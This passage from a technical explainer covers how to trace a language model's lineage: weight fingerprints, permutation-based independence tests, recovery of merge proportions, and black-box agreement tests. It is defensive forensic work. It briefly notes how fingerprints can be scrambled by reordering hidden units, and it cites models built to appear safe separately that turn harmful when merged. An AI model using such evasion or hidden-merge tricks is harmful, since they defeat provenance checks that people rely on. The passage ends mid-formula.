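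*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports the results in the table, including those for its own method, TrFP, which measures how much each layer changes the hidden state. A score of 1 means two models are identical by that measure.

| Method | Llemma and Llama 2 | Pruned models and Llama 2 | A model and its reordered copy | Average for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef, cosine | 0.51 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.03 |
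| HuRef, second score | 0.02 | 0.29–0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| REEF | 1.00 | 0.42–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| AttnDiff | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| TrFP | 1.00 | 0.88–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both versions of HuRef missed some relatives but never matched unrelated models. TrFP had the best result in the comparison, with no mistakes on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, but the researchers were testing their own method, and the test covered seven model families.

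The refusal-based method in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* averages a model's hidden states over harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones. The direction of the difference is the model's fingerprint. In a test on 76 popular derivatives of six base models, each derivative's fingerprint was closest to that of its true base. Cosine similarity to the base's fingerprint was at least 0.96 for quantized copies and between about 0.67 and 0.79 for merges, but below 0.1 for separately trained models.

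The true base was always one of the six, so this was a closed-set test. To handle other models, the paper suggests answering "unknown" when the highest cosine is below 0.2, but a pruned derivative of Llama 3.1 scored only about 0.3 with its siblings. Two models whose safety training somebody had deliberately broken scored about 0.5. A fraudster would probably want a model of that kind, so the responder should expect a weaker match than the averages suggest. Somebody could also scramble the fingerprint without changing the model's answers by reordering the numbers in the hidden state throughout the model. In a smaller comparison of 48 derivatives, HuRef and REEF also identified the right base every time.

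### How an independence test produces a valid p-value

A similarity score of 0.6 could be high for one method and typical of unrelated models for another, so the responder needs to know the probability that an unrelated model would match B this closely. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate this probability from the arbitrary order of the hidden units.

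B's developer set its starting weights at random, without favoring any hidden unit, and ordinary training methods treat all the units alike. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. So if the suspect model is unrelated to B, it should match B no better than it matches a randomly reordered copy of B.

The responder can make 99 reordered copies of B and measure how similar the suspect is to B and to each copy. If B is the most similar of the 100, the p-value is 0.01, because an unrelated model would produce that result only one time in 100. She can use any measure of similarity, since a poor one will miss relatives but won't raise the rate of false matches above one in 100.

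Getting a p-value of one in a billion this way would take a billion copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, which pairs each of B's hidden units with the most similar unit in the suspect, using each unit once. If a layer had four units and the models were unrelated, all 24 possible pairings would be equally likely, and each unit would be paired with its own counterpart only one time in 24. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a rough agreement would be extremely unlikely by chance. The test measures agreement with a rank correlation:

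r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position in B and its partner's position in the suspect. A standard formula converts r into a p-value for each layer. The test then combines the layers by adding up −2 ln p, as LINEUP does with the turns of a conversation.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values, including Llama 2 and Llemma, whose p-value was too small for the computer to represent. Llama 2's p-values with four unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

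Training on the same text did not cause false matches. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They applied four tests at four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual among that many. S would also count as independent of B, because the test checks only whether two models share the same random starting weights.

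The guarantee holds only if B's training treated its hidden units alike, but it doesn't depend on how the suspect was made. B's developer can therefore trust a low p-value without trusting whoever made the suspect. A high p-value is less informative, because reordering F's units after fine-tuning will make F look unrelated to B.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases. In most current language models, each hidden unit multiplies two results, each computed with its own set of weights. Anyone who reorders the units has to move both sets together. The test pairs up the two models' units using one set, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the pairings agree. They should agree if the models are related, even when the units have been reordered, and only by chance if the models are unrelated.

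The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as valid p-values should be. It still linked a Llama 2 derivative to Llama 2 when the researchers replaced any one of the derivative's 32 blocks of hidden units with a new block trained to do the same job. It can also compare individual layers of models with different designs, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had cut down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

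Neither test determines which of two related models came first. B and the laptop's model could also have a tiny p-value if both came from an older model that the responder hasn't considered.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE. Soon afterwards, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub, arguing that Huawei had made the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The main evidence was how the spread of the attention weights changed from layer to layer. The two models' patterns had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs and more than 0.9 for known derivatives.

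Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying it had developed the model itself and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, The Decoder reported. The lab also acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. A lab can use another project's code and still train a model from scratch, because code contains no trained weights. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir write that the argument continued in the international press and that no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

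The correlation of 0.927 was high enough to justify a closer look, but it isn't a p-value, which would give the chance of unrelated models matching at least that closely. For two curves of 48 independent points, the textbook formula gives a chance of less than one in 10 million for a correlation of 0.7. Yet unrelated models reached about 0.7 in a study of only 14 models, which form at most 91 pairs. The formula fails because neighbouring layers resemble each other and many models follow similar trends from the first layer to the last. The formula would be just as misleading for 0.927, and 91 pairs are too few to show how often unrelated models reach that correlation.

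Comparing the weights, which both companies had published, would have been much more informative. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, so each of its layers has many separate blocks of hidden units and uses only some of them for each token. Qwen2.5-14B has one block per layer. An investigator therefore couldn't have compared the whole models position by position, but could have compared the attention tables directly if they had the same dimensions, and used Zhu and colleagues' second test on the blocks of hidden units.

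Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with a different design whose makers had taken some of its layers from Mistral. Their test showed that the two models shared some attention tables and the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers.

A tiny p-value would have been very hard for Huawei to explain. A high one would have helped its case without proving it, because reordering or very long further training might have hidden a relationship. Huawei could then have shown a neutral examiner copies of the weights saved during the first days of training. If the model began from random values, the earliest copies would contain them, and later copies would show how those values became Pangu.

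### Two tools that check a model's parent

Bin Adil and Aamir cite the Pangu dispute as one reason they built modelDNA, which combines the cosine of the weights, the spread curves, singular values and a comparison of some small lists of scaling factors. To save time, it reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model that might take up 15 GB. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each kind of table in each layer, always at the same positions in models with the same dimensions. These roughly half a million weights are enough to estimate a cosine to within about 0.001. A scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary laptop.

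The tool converts the four signals into a probability for each candidate parent. If it can't calculate a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence doesn't count as a match. It names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. If two candidates from the same family reach that threshold and are within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on derivatives whose parents the publishers had documented. In the main test, it picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 derivatives. None of the 107 unrelated pairs reached a probability of 0.90, but that is too few pairs to establish a very low error rate. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66, although the researchers also write that nothing fell between 0.50 and 0.90, which contradicts the 0.66 figure.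 They left out wrong candidates from the right family because those models are related to the derivative, so the test doesn't measure how well the tool separates close relatives.

The tool's errors could mislead the responder. It returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, a derivative whose makers had stacked copied layers to expand a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It also reported the different layer counts, but a hurried reader could take the verdict as evidence that SOLAR had no parent. The tool gave no verdict on a 4-bit copy in a format it couldn't unpack, though the signals it could calculate ranked the right parent first. It labeled a very light fine-tune as a quantized copy, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that it can also label a 4-bit copy as a fine-tune. If Q were on the laptop, the tool would probably lead the responder to B but might describe Q as F.

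M would be harder to recognise. When all of a merge's parents come from one family, the scan detects a relationship with that family but doesn't detect that the model is a merge. If the user supplies the likely parents, a separate function estimates the proportions in which they were merged.

Cisco has released a similar tool, the Model Provenance Kit, with data on about 150 base models. It starts by comparing the models' configuration files, which describe their design. If these don't settle the question, it compares five features of the weights, including their cosine similarity and the geometry of the embedding table. It also compares tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, but leaves them out of the final score because unrelated models, such as StableLM and Pythia, often use the same one.

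The kit misjudged four of 111 pairs of models, about half of which were related. All four involved drastic changes, such as cutting a 12-layer model down to four narrower layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. All four also appear to be related pairs that the kit missed, which would mean it found 51 of 55 related pairs and made no false matches.

The responder should rely on the kit only when it has gone past the first stage and compared the weights. Cisco says that the kit can confidently classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, but also that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights. The second statement is clearly right, because all 21 of Zhu and colleagues' models had the same design, yet 141 of the 210 pairs were unrelated.

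### Why nobody has charted them all

At two minutes per repository, modelDNA would need about 11 years on one computer, or about six weeks on 100, to scan the nearly 3 million repositories on Hugging Face. The results would take up roughly 4.5 TB, which is manageable. But there would be more than 4 trillion pairs of models to compare, and many repositories contain LoRA add-ons, which don't have a full set of weights to compare.

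Comparing each model only with known base models would require far fewer comparisons. That would group the descendants of B together, but it wouldn't show that M came from F. Bin Adil and Aamir describe two projects, MoTHer and Model Atlas, that try to reconstruct whole family trees. They infer which model is the parent from the distances between models' weights and from assumptions about how such trees usually grow. Both projects' papers list undocumented merges and distillation as unsolved problems. Bin Adil and Aamir's own public map covers 55 models, for which they made 475 comparisons.

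### What remains of the random start

A model's weights can also retain traces of the random values they had when training began. A computer generates these values from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same values under the same conditions. Even before training, the random values make a model slightly more likely to produce some tokens than others. A method called SeedPrints checks finished models for these tendencies. Bin Adil and Aamir cite SeedPrints as evidence that the tendencies persist through training and as a source of properly calibrated tests.

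Such traces can be extremely faint in any one weight and still be detectable across the whole model. If the final weights have a correlation of r with the starting values, then across n weights that correlation is about r√n standard deviations above what chance would produce. A correlation of 0.001 would be undetectable in 1,000 weights, at 0.03 standard deviations, but in a billion weights it would be about 32 standard deviations above chance.

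In November 2026, Unemployment Labs used traces like these to identify hardware. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* concludes that four Chinese companies created six recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. The models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Traces in earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

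The method relies on how a chip fills a table with random numbers. The chip divides the work among many threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores it has, so the same seed gives different arrangements of numbers on different chips. The investigators searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for the best match to each model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched chips with 148 cores, and the other four matched chips with 152. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the whole finding depends on this inferred thread count.

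Chance does not plausibly explain the matches. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above average, while the strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the investigators reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

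The traces show which chip generated the starting values, and Unemployment Labs only infers that the same kind of chip did the training. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern, though the investigators have ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the other five models. The weights don't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke export law.

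The same traces are also evidence of a model's lineage. Kimi K3.1-Pro began from the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests it may be K3 with further training. A shared seed doesn't prove this, because a developer can use one seed for two separate training runs. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are Hopper-era, but one small part matches Blackwell, which suggests that Moonshot added a new component to an older model. F, M and Q would all retain traces of B's starting values, so finding them in the laptop's model would connect it to B but wouldn't show which of the three it was.

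## Can a merged model be separated into its parents?

Suppose the model on the fraudster's laptop is M, and the responder has already traced it to B by comparing weights. M's maker created it by merging F and G, both fine-tunes of B. The responder wants to find both because the fault that worries her could have come from either.

A responder who has only the merged model M can't recover its parents, F and G. If one of M's weights is 0.42, the parents' weights could have been 0.40 and 0.44, or 0.30 and 0.54, and nothing in M shows which. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) describes a kind of merging that lets people rebuild an approximation of each parent's changes, but only because the person making the merge stores extra data for that purpose. With an ordinary merge, the responder needs copies of F and G. If they are among her candidate models, she can often work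 out that M contains them, and in what proportions.

### Why a merge is close to a weighted sum

Mergekit is a common tool for merging models. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that mergekit matches the parents' tables of weights by name and combines them by the rule the user gives in a short recipe. The usual rules produce similar results.

| Rule | What it does | Is the result a weighted sum? |
|---|---|---|
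| Linear | Averages the parents in chosen proportions | Exactly |
| Task arithmetic | Adds a chosen multiple of each parent's changes to the base | Exactly, if the base counts as an ingredient |
| SLERP | Follows an arc from one parent to the other | Very nearly |
| TIES | Drops small changes and those that conflict with the majority, then combines the rest | Roughly |
| DARE | Drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate | On average |

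*Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) writes task arithmetic as the base plus a multiple of each parent's changes. Rearranging this gives

M = B + λ₁(F − B) + λ₂(G − B) = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)B + λ₁F + λ₂G

so the three shares add up to 1. SLERP departs from a straight average only if the parents are far apart. Bin Adil and Aamir put the cosine between typical parents at 0.99 or more, and at 0.99 the midpoint of the arc contains 0.501 of each parent instead of 0.5. With DARE, if the recipe keeps 60% of the changes, a change of 0.006 becomes either 0 or 0.010, which still averages 0.006. TIES is the least certain case. It doesn't drop changes at random, so its errors needn't cancel out, and Bin Adil and Aamir's only real test of it used TIES and DARE together.

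The parents of a merged model are very similar because they nearly always share a base model. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, averaging two separately trained models usually produces a model that works badly, because their hidden units are in unrelated orders. Fine-tunes of one base keep the base's order, so they avoid this problem.

### Finding the proportions

This similarity makes merging possible but makes the proportions harder to recover. Suppose each model has only three weights:

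- B = (10, 10, 10)
- F = (10.2, 10, 10)
- G = (10, 10.4, 10)
- M = (10.12, 10.16, 10)

An ordinary regression finds the multiples of B, F and G whose sum is closest to M. With these exact numbers, it gives 0.6 of F, 0.4 of G and none of B. But if M's third weight were 10.05, perhaps because of a little further training, the best fit would be 0.35 of F, 0.275 of G and 0.38 of B. A half-percent change in a weight that neither parent had altered would cut F's share almost in half. To fit the extra 0.05, the shares must total 1.005. Because the models' weights are large compared with the differences between them, even that slight increase in the total greatly changes the individual shares.

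The solution is to require the shares to add up to exactly 1. That is the same as subtracting B from every model and fitting only the differences:

M − B ≈ β₁(F − B) + β₂(G − B)

Here M − B is (0.12, 0.16, 0), F − B is (0.2, 0, 0) and G − B is (0, 0.4, 0). F's share is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6 and G's is 0.16/0.4 = 0.4. If M's third weight is 10.05, the shares stay the same and the extra 0.05 is the residual, the part of M that the fit doesn't account for.

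This works well when the parents' changes point in unrelated directions, and most do. Li and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.023 between the changes in different fine-tunes of the same base, across 16 families of language models. But if G is a fine-tune of F, or both learned from much the same data, their changes will be similar, and moving some of the share between them will hardly affect the fit. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, warns the user when the correlation between two candidates' changes is above 0.95. It runs the regression on the same sampled weights it uses to check a model's parent, so it needs no further download.

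### Deciding whether the model is a merge at all

The regression returns shares for any model, including one that nobody merged. A close fit proves little, because F alone has a cosine of 0.99995 with M in the example. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore ask how much better the mixture fits than the best single parent does:

gain = 1 − (residual of the mixture) / (residual of the best single parent)

An exact merge has a gain near 1, and a merge with some later fine-tuning has a gain around 0.4. A model that isn't a merge still has a gain around 0.25, which they attribute to chance, but geometry could also explain it. If three unrelated fine-tunes are each one unit from B, each is 1.41 units from either of the others but only 1.22 units from the midpoint between them, because averaging two models halves the changes in each. The squared distance falls by 25%, although the third model contains nothing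 from the other two.

To avoid calling such models merges, modelDNA confirms a merge only when the gain is at least 0.30. The margin is narrow, so the tool will fail to confirm some genuine merges.

### Three models with known parents

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three descendants of Mistral-7B. NeuralPipe-7B is a SLERP merge of two fine-tunes in proportions that vary by layer. In the attention tables, one parent's share was 0 in the first layer and 1 in the last, rising and falling in between. In the blocks of hidden units, the pattern was reversed. The recovered shares correlated with the published recipe at 0.999 for attention, with no error above 0.048, and at 0.970 for the hidden units. The main error for the hidden units was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and no method could separate them. The mixture removed 78% of the residual, so the tool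 reported a merge.

Monarch-7B was harder to separate. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Monarch-7B*, lists three parents, which its maker combined using DARE and TIES with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The regression recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, and gave the base about −0.01. Yet the gain was only 0.219, lower than the typical score for a model that isn't a merge, and the tool classified the result as ambiguous. According to the card, the recipe kept only 60% to 65% of each parent's changes. At 60%, the random error that DARE adds is about 80% as large as the changes. Over half a million sampled weights, these errors largely cancel out in the estimated shares, but they all remain in the residual.

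The changes in two of Monarch's parents were also correlated at 0.987, which set off the tool's warning. This makes the split between them about six times as uncertain as it would be if the changes were unrelated. The large sample probably kept the error small here, but a responder who didn't already know the recipe would have been right to distrust the split.

AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch and is not a new merge. With Monarch and two decoys as candidate parents, the regression assigned a share of 1.000 to Monarch and roughly 0 to each decoy, and the tool correctly reported a single parent.

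These are good results, but three models from one family can't establish an error rate. The tool also rejects merges that change the number of layers, because it can't match up their tables.

### When a parent is missing from the list

When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool AlphaMonarch's grandparents but left out Monarch, one grandparent received a share of 0.44. The regression had assigned changes that AlphaMonarch inherited through Monarch to the nearest available ancestors, so the share was not a proportion anyone had used to make AlphaMonarch. The low gain stopped the tool from reporting a merge, but someone who looked only at the shares could wrongly conclude that AlphaMonarch was made by merging its grandparents directly.

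The same thing happens in the three-number example if G is missing. The best fit is then 0.6 of F and 0.4 of B, so B appears to have supplied G's share. The gain is 0.2 at most, which is too low for a merge. The responder would have evidence that F is a parent of M, but she shouldn't conclude that M is 40% unmodified B.

A missing intermediate merge matters less. Scharff and colleagues describe developers merging models that are already merges, as they did to make BgGPT, a Bulgarian language model. If someone averages F and G, then averages the result with H, another fine-tune of B, the final model is 25% F, 25% G and 50% H. A responder with F, G and H could recover those shares without the intermediate model, provided nobody trained the intermediate model further before the second merge. She couldn't tell whether the maker had merged the models in one step or two.

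Finding the candidates may be the hardest part. The Qwen family has 28,908 listed fine-tunes, not counting adapters. If B had that many, there would be about 418 million possible pairs of parents. She could make a shortlist by comparing each candidate's changes with M's. In the example, M's changes have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with F's and 0.8 with G's, while unrelated fine-tunes should score close to zero. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to suggest candidates automatically from modelDNA's scans, but they haven't built this. She couldn't find G this way if its maker never published it.

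Public records can also omit a parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) studies lineage on Hugging Face and keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merge. This avoids counting a merge several times in its statistics, but a responder who used the resulting dataset could miss F because G had more downloads.

### Can other methods find several parents?

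There is little independent work on recovering a merge's recipe. Horwitz and colleagues call lineage with several parents largely unexplored, although they found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method for reconstructing family trees, but it leaves out merges because a tree allows each model only one parent.

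Several groups have tested whether their fingerprints can link EvoLLM-JP-7B, a weighted merge, to its three known parents. Zhang and colleagues' AttnDiff gave similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 1.00. *FNF* (2026), which compares patterns of activity inside models, also matched all three. But these tests only show that the merge resembles each parent. All three parents are fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, so a fourth fine-tune that was not used in the merge might score almost as high. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the cosine similarity between the merge's weights and each parent's was about 0.999, so it can't be used to tell how much each parent contributed.

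*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of one. It compares the models' outputs and tests whether the candidate closest to the suspect is unusually close. If so, it adds that candidate to the set and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when none stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set included both ancestors 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. However, the two ancestors were a parent and a grandparent in a chain of fine-tunes, not the parents of a merge. The other candidates were also chosen as unrelated models, whereas the responder would have to distinguish F and G from their siblings.

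Li and colleagues' method can show that M came from B rather than the reverse, but it doesn't identify the parents that went into the merge. For each of two models, it compares the direction to the other with the direction to a third member of the family. The directions from B to F and G are at right angles. In the three-number example, the directions from F to B and G have a cosine of 0.45, because both include undoing F's changes. The parent is therefore the model from which the two directions are less alike. For merges of two fine-tunes, this gave the right order 96% to 97% of the time with one comparison model, and at least 97.5% of the time with all the available ones.

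### Whom to warn, and whom to blame

If the regression finds F and G in M, the responder knows which two models to test for the fault and whose makers to warn. She can also look for other merges that contain them. But shares of 0.6 and 0.4 don't mean that F is 60% responsible for the fraudulent message.

The shares are ambiguous even as a description of the weights. In the example, F has the larger share, but G moved M further from B (0.16 against 0.12) because G's own changes were bigger. In NeuralPipe, the overall shares of 0.64 and 0.36 are averages over layers, and a parent's share in any one layer could be anything from 0 to 1.

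Behaviour follows the shares even less closely. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen models with their bases, in proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. As the base's share grew, scores on a test of toxic writing got worse, then levelled off near the base's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. Planted fingerprints also differ in how well they survive merging. Over 60% of the answers planted by Nasery, Hayase and colleagues survived when the marked model's share was at least 50%, whereas MergePrint's single answer survived at least 93% of the time at a share of 10%.

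A merged model can also do something that neither parent does. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears when the product of two weights is above 0.2. The weights are 1 and 0 in F, and 0 and 1 in G, so both products are 0 and testing each model separately would not reveal the behaviour. Averaging the models makes both weights 0.5, which raises the product to 0.25, and the behaviour appears. Real models multiply many such quantities across their layers. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models built to seem safe separately that gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time after merging.

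The responder could learn more by rebuilding M from the recovered recipe, leaving out one parent's changes at a time, and checking whether the fault disappears. This would often identify the source if only one parent had the fault. In the product example, however, leaving out either parent's changes would eliminate the behaviour, so each parent would count as fully responsible under this test. Any division of the blame would then depend on a rule people chose rather than on a measurement.

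The fault may not come from either parent. If the fraudster trained M on scam messages after the merge, the regression could still find F and G, but the changes from that training would be in the residual. She should still report her findings to the makers of both models as a reason to test them, without attaching a percentage to either.

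## Can descent be detected without the weights, or after distillation?

Suppose the fraudster's model runs behind a chat service, so the responder can question it but can't get its files. She wants to know whether it descends from B, and B's developer planted no secret answers in B. She can send both models the same ordinary prompts and see how often they agree. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's habits in place, so F should agree with B more often than an unrelated model does. But models can also agree because they learned from similar text, or because one imitates the other, as S imitates B without having any of its weights.

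### Comparing agreement with a baseline

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turned this idea into a statistical test. The researchers send two models the same short, random prompts and compare only the first token of each reply. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. The similarity of the two models, μ, is the share of prompts on which both produce the same first token.

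Any two models will agree on some prompts, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which have similar abilities to the candidate parent but are not ancestors of the suspect. The test identifies the candidate as the parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the service agrees with B on 62% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the 17-point gap is about 13 standard errors, far more than chance would produce.

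Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 10 base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, plus their derivatives, and the other had 57 smaller base models and 383 derivatives. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parents (recall), and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct (precision). Precision was close to 100% when the investigator already suspected a particular parent.

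Using more prompts identifies more parents but also produces more false accusations. In the larger collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A two-point gap, such as 47% against 45%, is 1.6 standard errors with 3,000 prompts but 4.9 with 30,000. The larger test would correctly detect the gap, but similar training data, rather than descent, could have caused it. The test's 5% error limit covers only false detections of a gap, so it doesn't limit how often a real gap is wrongly attributed to descent.

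The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which was more varied. If none of the controls can write code, for example, any two coding models will look related. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the host isn't trying to defeat the test.

The test can also fail to identify a model when the listed candidates are closely related. If there are several candidates, the most similar one must beat all the others as well as the controls. If the responder listed both B and F, and the service agreed with them almost equally often, the test would identify neither.

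### Family trees built from answers

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compare many models at once with a method from genetics. They treat each prompt as a gene and each possible next token as a variant of that gene. They put 128 prompts to every model 32 times each, to estimate how often it produces each variant. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities for a token, and the sums cover every token and prompt. The distance between the models is −ln S. If B continues a prompt with "the" 60% of the time and "a" 40% of the time, and F splits evenly between the two, the distance on that prompt is only 0.02. A model that answers "the" 10% of the time and "its" 90% of the time is at a distance of 2.4 from B.

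A standard algorithm then arranges the models in a tree that fits these distances. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models, and most grouped into their known families. In a smaller test on five descendants of Mistral-7B, the method reproduced the true tree exactly when it used maths prompts. With code prompts, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

A tree is useful for exploring a large collection, but it is weaker evidence in a particular case than Nikolić and colleagues' test. The algorithm places every model in the tree, even one with no relatives in the collection, and gives no error rate for the placement. It also puts every model at the tip of a branch, so B would appear beside F instead of at the fork where F split off, and M could have only one parent.

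Some branches also mixed models that don't descend from one another. Pythia, OPT, Falcon and GPT-3 models ended up close together, although they came from four different organisations. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

### When shared data looks like shared descent

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that shared training data can also mislead Nikolić and colleagues' test. They used two Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, which EleutherAI trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models' outputs matched on 80% of prompts. One model's outputs matched those of two of its fine-tunes on 82% and 77% of prompts, and those of ten models from other developers on 49% to 65%. The test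 gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two separately trained models, which would wrongly identify one as the parent of the other. The prompts came from the models' training text, which may have made their outputs match more often than they would on other prompts.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how much similarity each kind of relationship between models produces. They gave 250 fixed prompts, mostly factual questions, to 32 open models from nine families. For each prompt, they listed the 20 tokens that each model rated most likely near its final layer. The score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged over the prompts. Two lists with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. Because models share common words whatever the prompt, Wu and colleagues subtracted the overlap between lists for different prompts.

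| Relationship | Pairs | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tune and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models that shared only training data were at least as alike as the fine-tunes and their bases. The pairs with the same data were Pythia models of different sizes, but the result doesn't depend on their common developer or design. RWKV models, which came from another project and have a different architecture, were trained on the same text collection and resembled the Pythia models as closely as the Pythia models resembled each other.

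The likeness doesn't come only from both models knowing the right answers. Two Pythia models already had a corrected score of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when the right answer was among their top 20 tokens only 2% of the time.

So the responder can't tell from a moderate score whether the service's model inherited B's weights or learned from the same web pages as B. A very high score is better evidence of inheritance. All three fine-tunes in the table had undergone heavy further training, and a lighter one, the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B, had an uncorrected score of 0.81 with its base. None of the Pythia pairs in the table scored above 0.51. Q would probably score very high too, since 4-bit copies of two models scored 0.82 and 0.85 with the originals.

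Even when the true base was on the list, the closest match was usually another model. Wu and colleagues looked for the bases of five DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its reasoning model, R1. Among 33 candidates, the true base came first once and second four times. In those four cases, an instruction-following version of the same base came first twice, another R1 distillation once and a newer Qwen model once. When they removed the true base from the list, a relative still came first every time, so a responder whose list lacked the true base would get a plausible wrong answer.

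*DistDNA* (2026), another fingerprinting study, warns that similar answers are not enough to support a claim of copied weights or shared ancestry. It recommends finding documents or evidence from the weights before acting on a match.

### Agreement on unusual mistakes

A test can reduce the effect of common knowledge by asking questions that the parent model gets wrong. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) searches for multiple-choice questions to which the parent gives a confident wrong answer, even when the options are reordered. It then drops questions on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake. The principle is the same as in the Llama3-V case, where two models misread the same ancient characters.

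In one comparison, the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the source model on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the instruction-following version matched the source on 39 and the unrelated model on 10. Across 770 pairs made from 56 public models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

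The responder could use this method because she can run B herself, and choosing the questions requires only B's probabilities. The method should be less sensitive to shared data than a count of ordinary agreements. However, two models can learn the same mistake from the same web page, and the search would remove that question only if the unrelated model had learned that mistake too. Like Nikolić and colleagues, the researchers assume that the host doesn't try to detect the questions or change the answers.

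### Traces of the order of training

Developers normally shuffle their training examples, so two models trained on the same text will almost certainly have seen it in different orders. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this to distinguish descent from shared data. A model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and its fine-tunes inherit that pattern. If the service runs F, it should predict the last examples in B's training slightly better than the first ones. An independent model should not show this pattern, even if it was trained on exactly the same examples.

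For each training passage xᵢ, the test calculates

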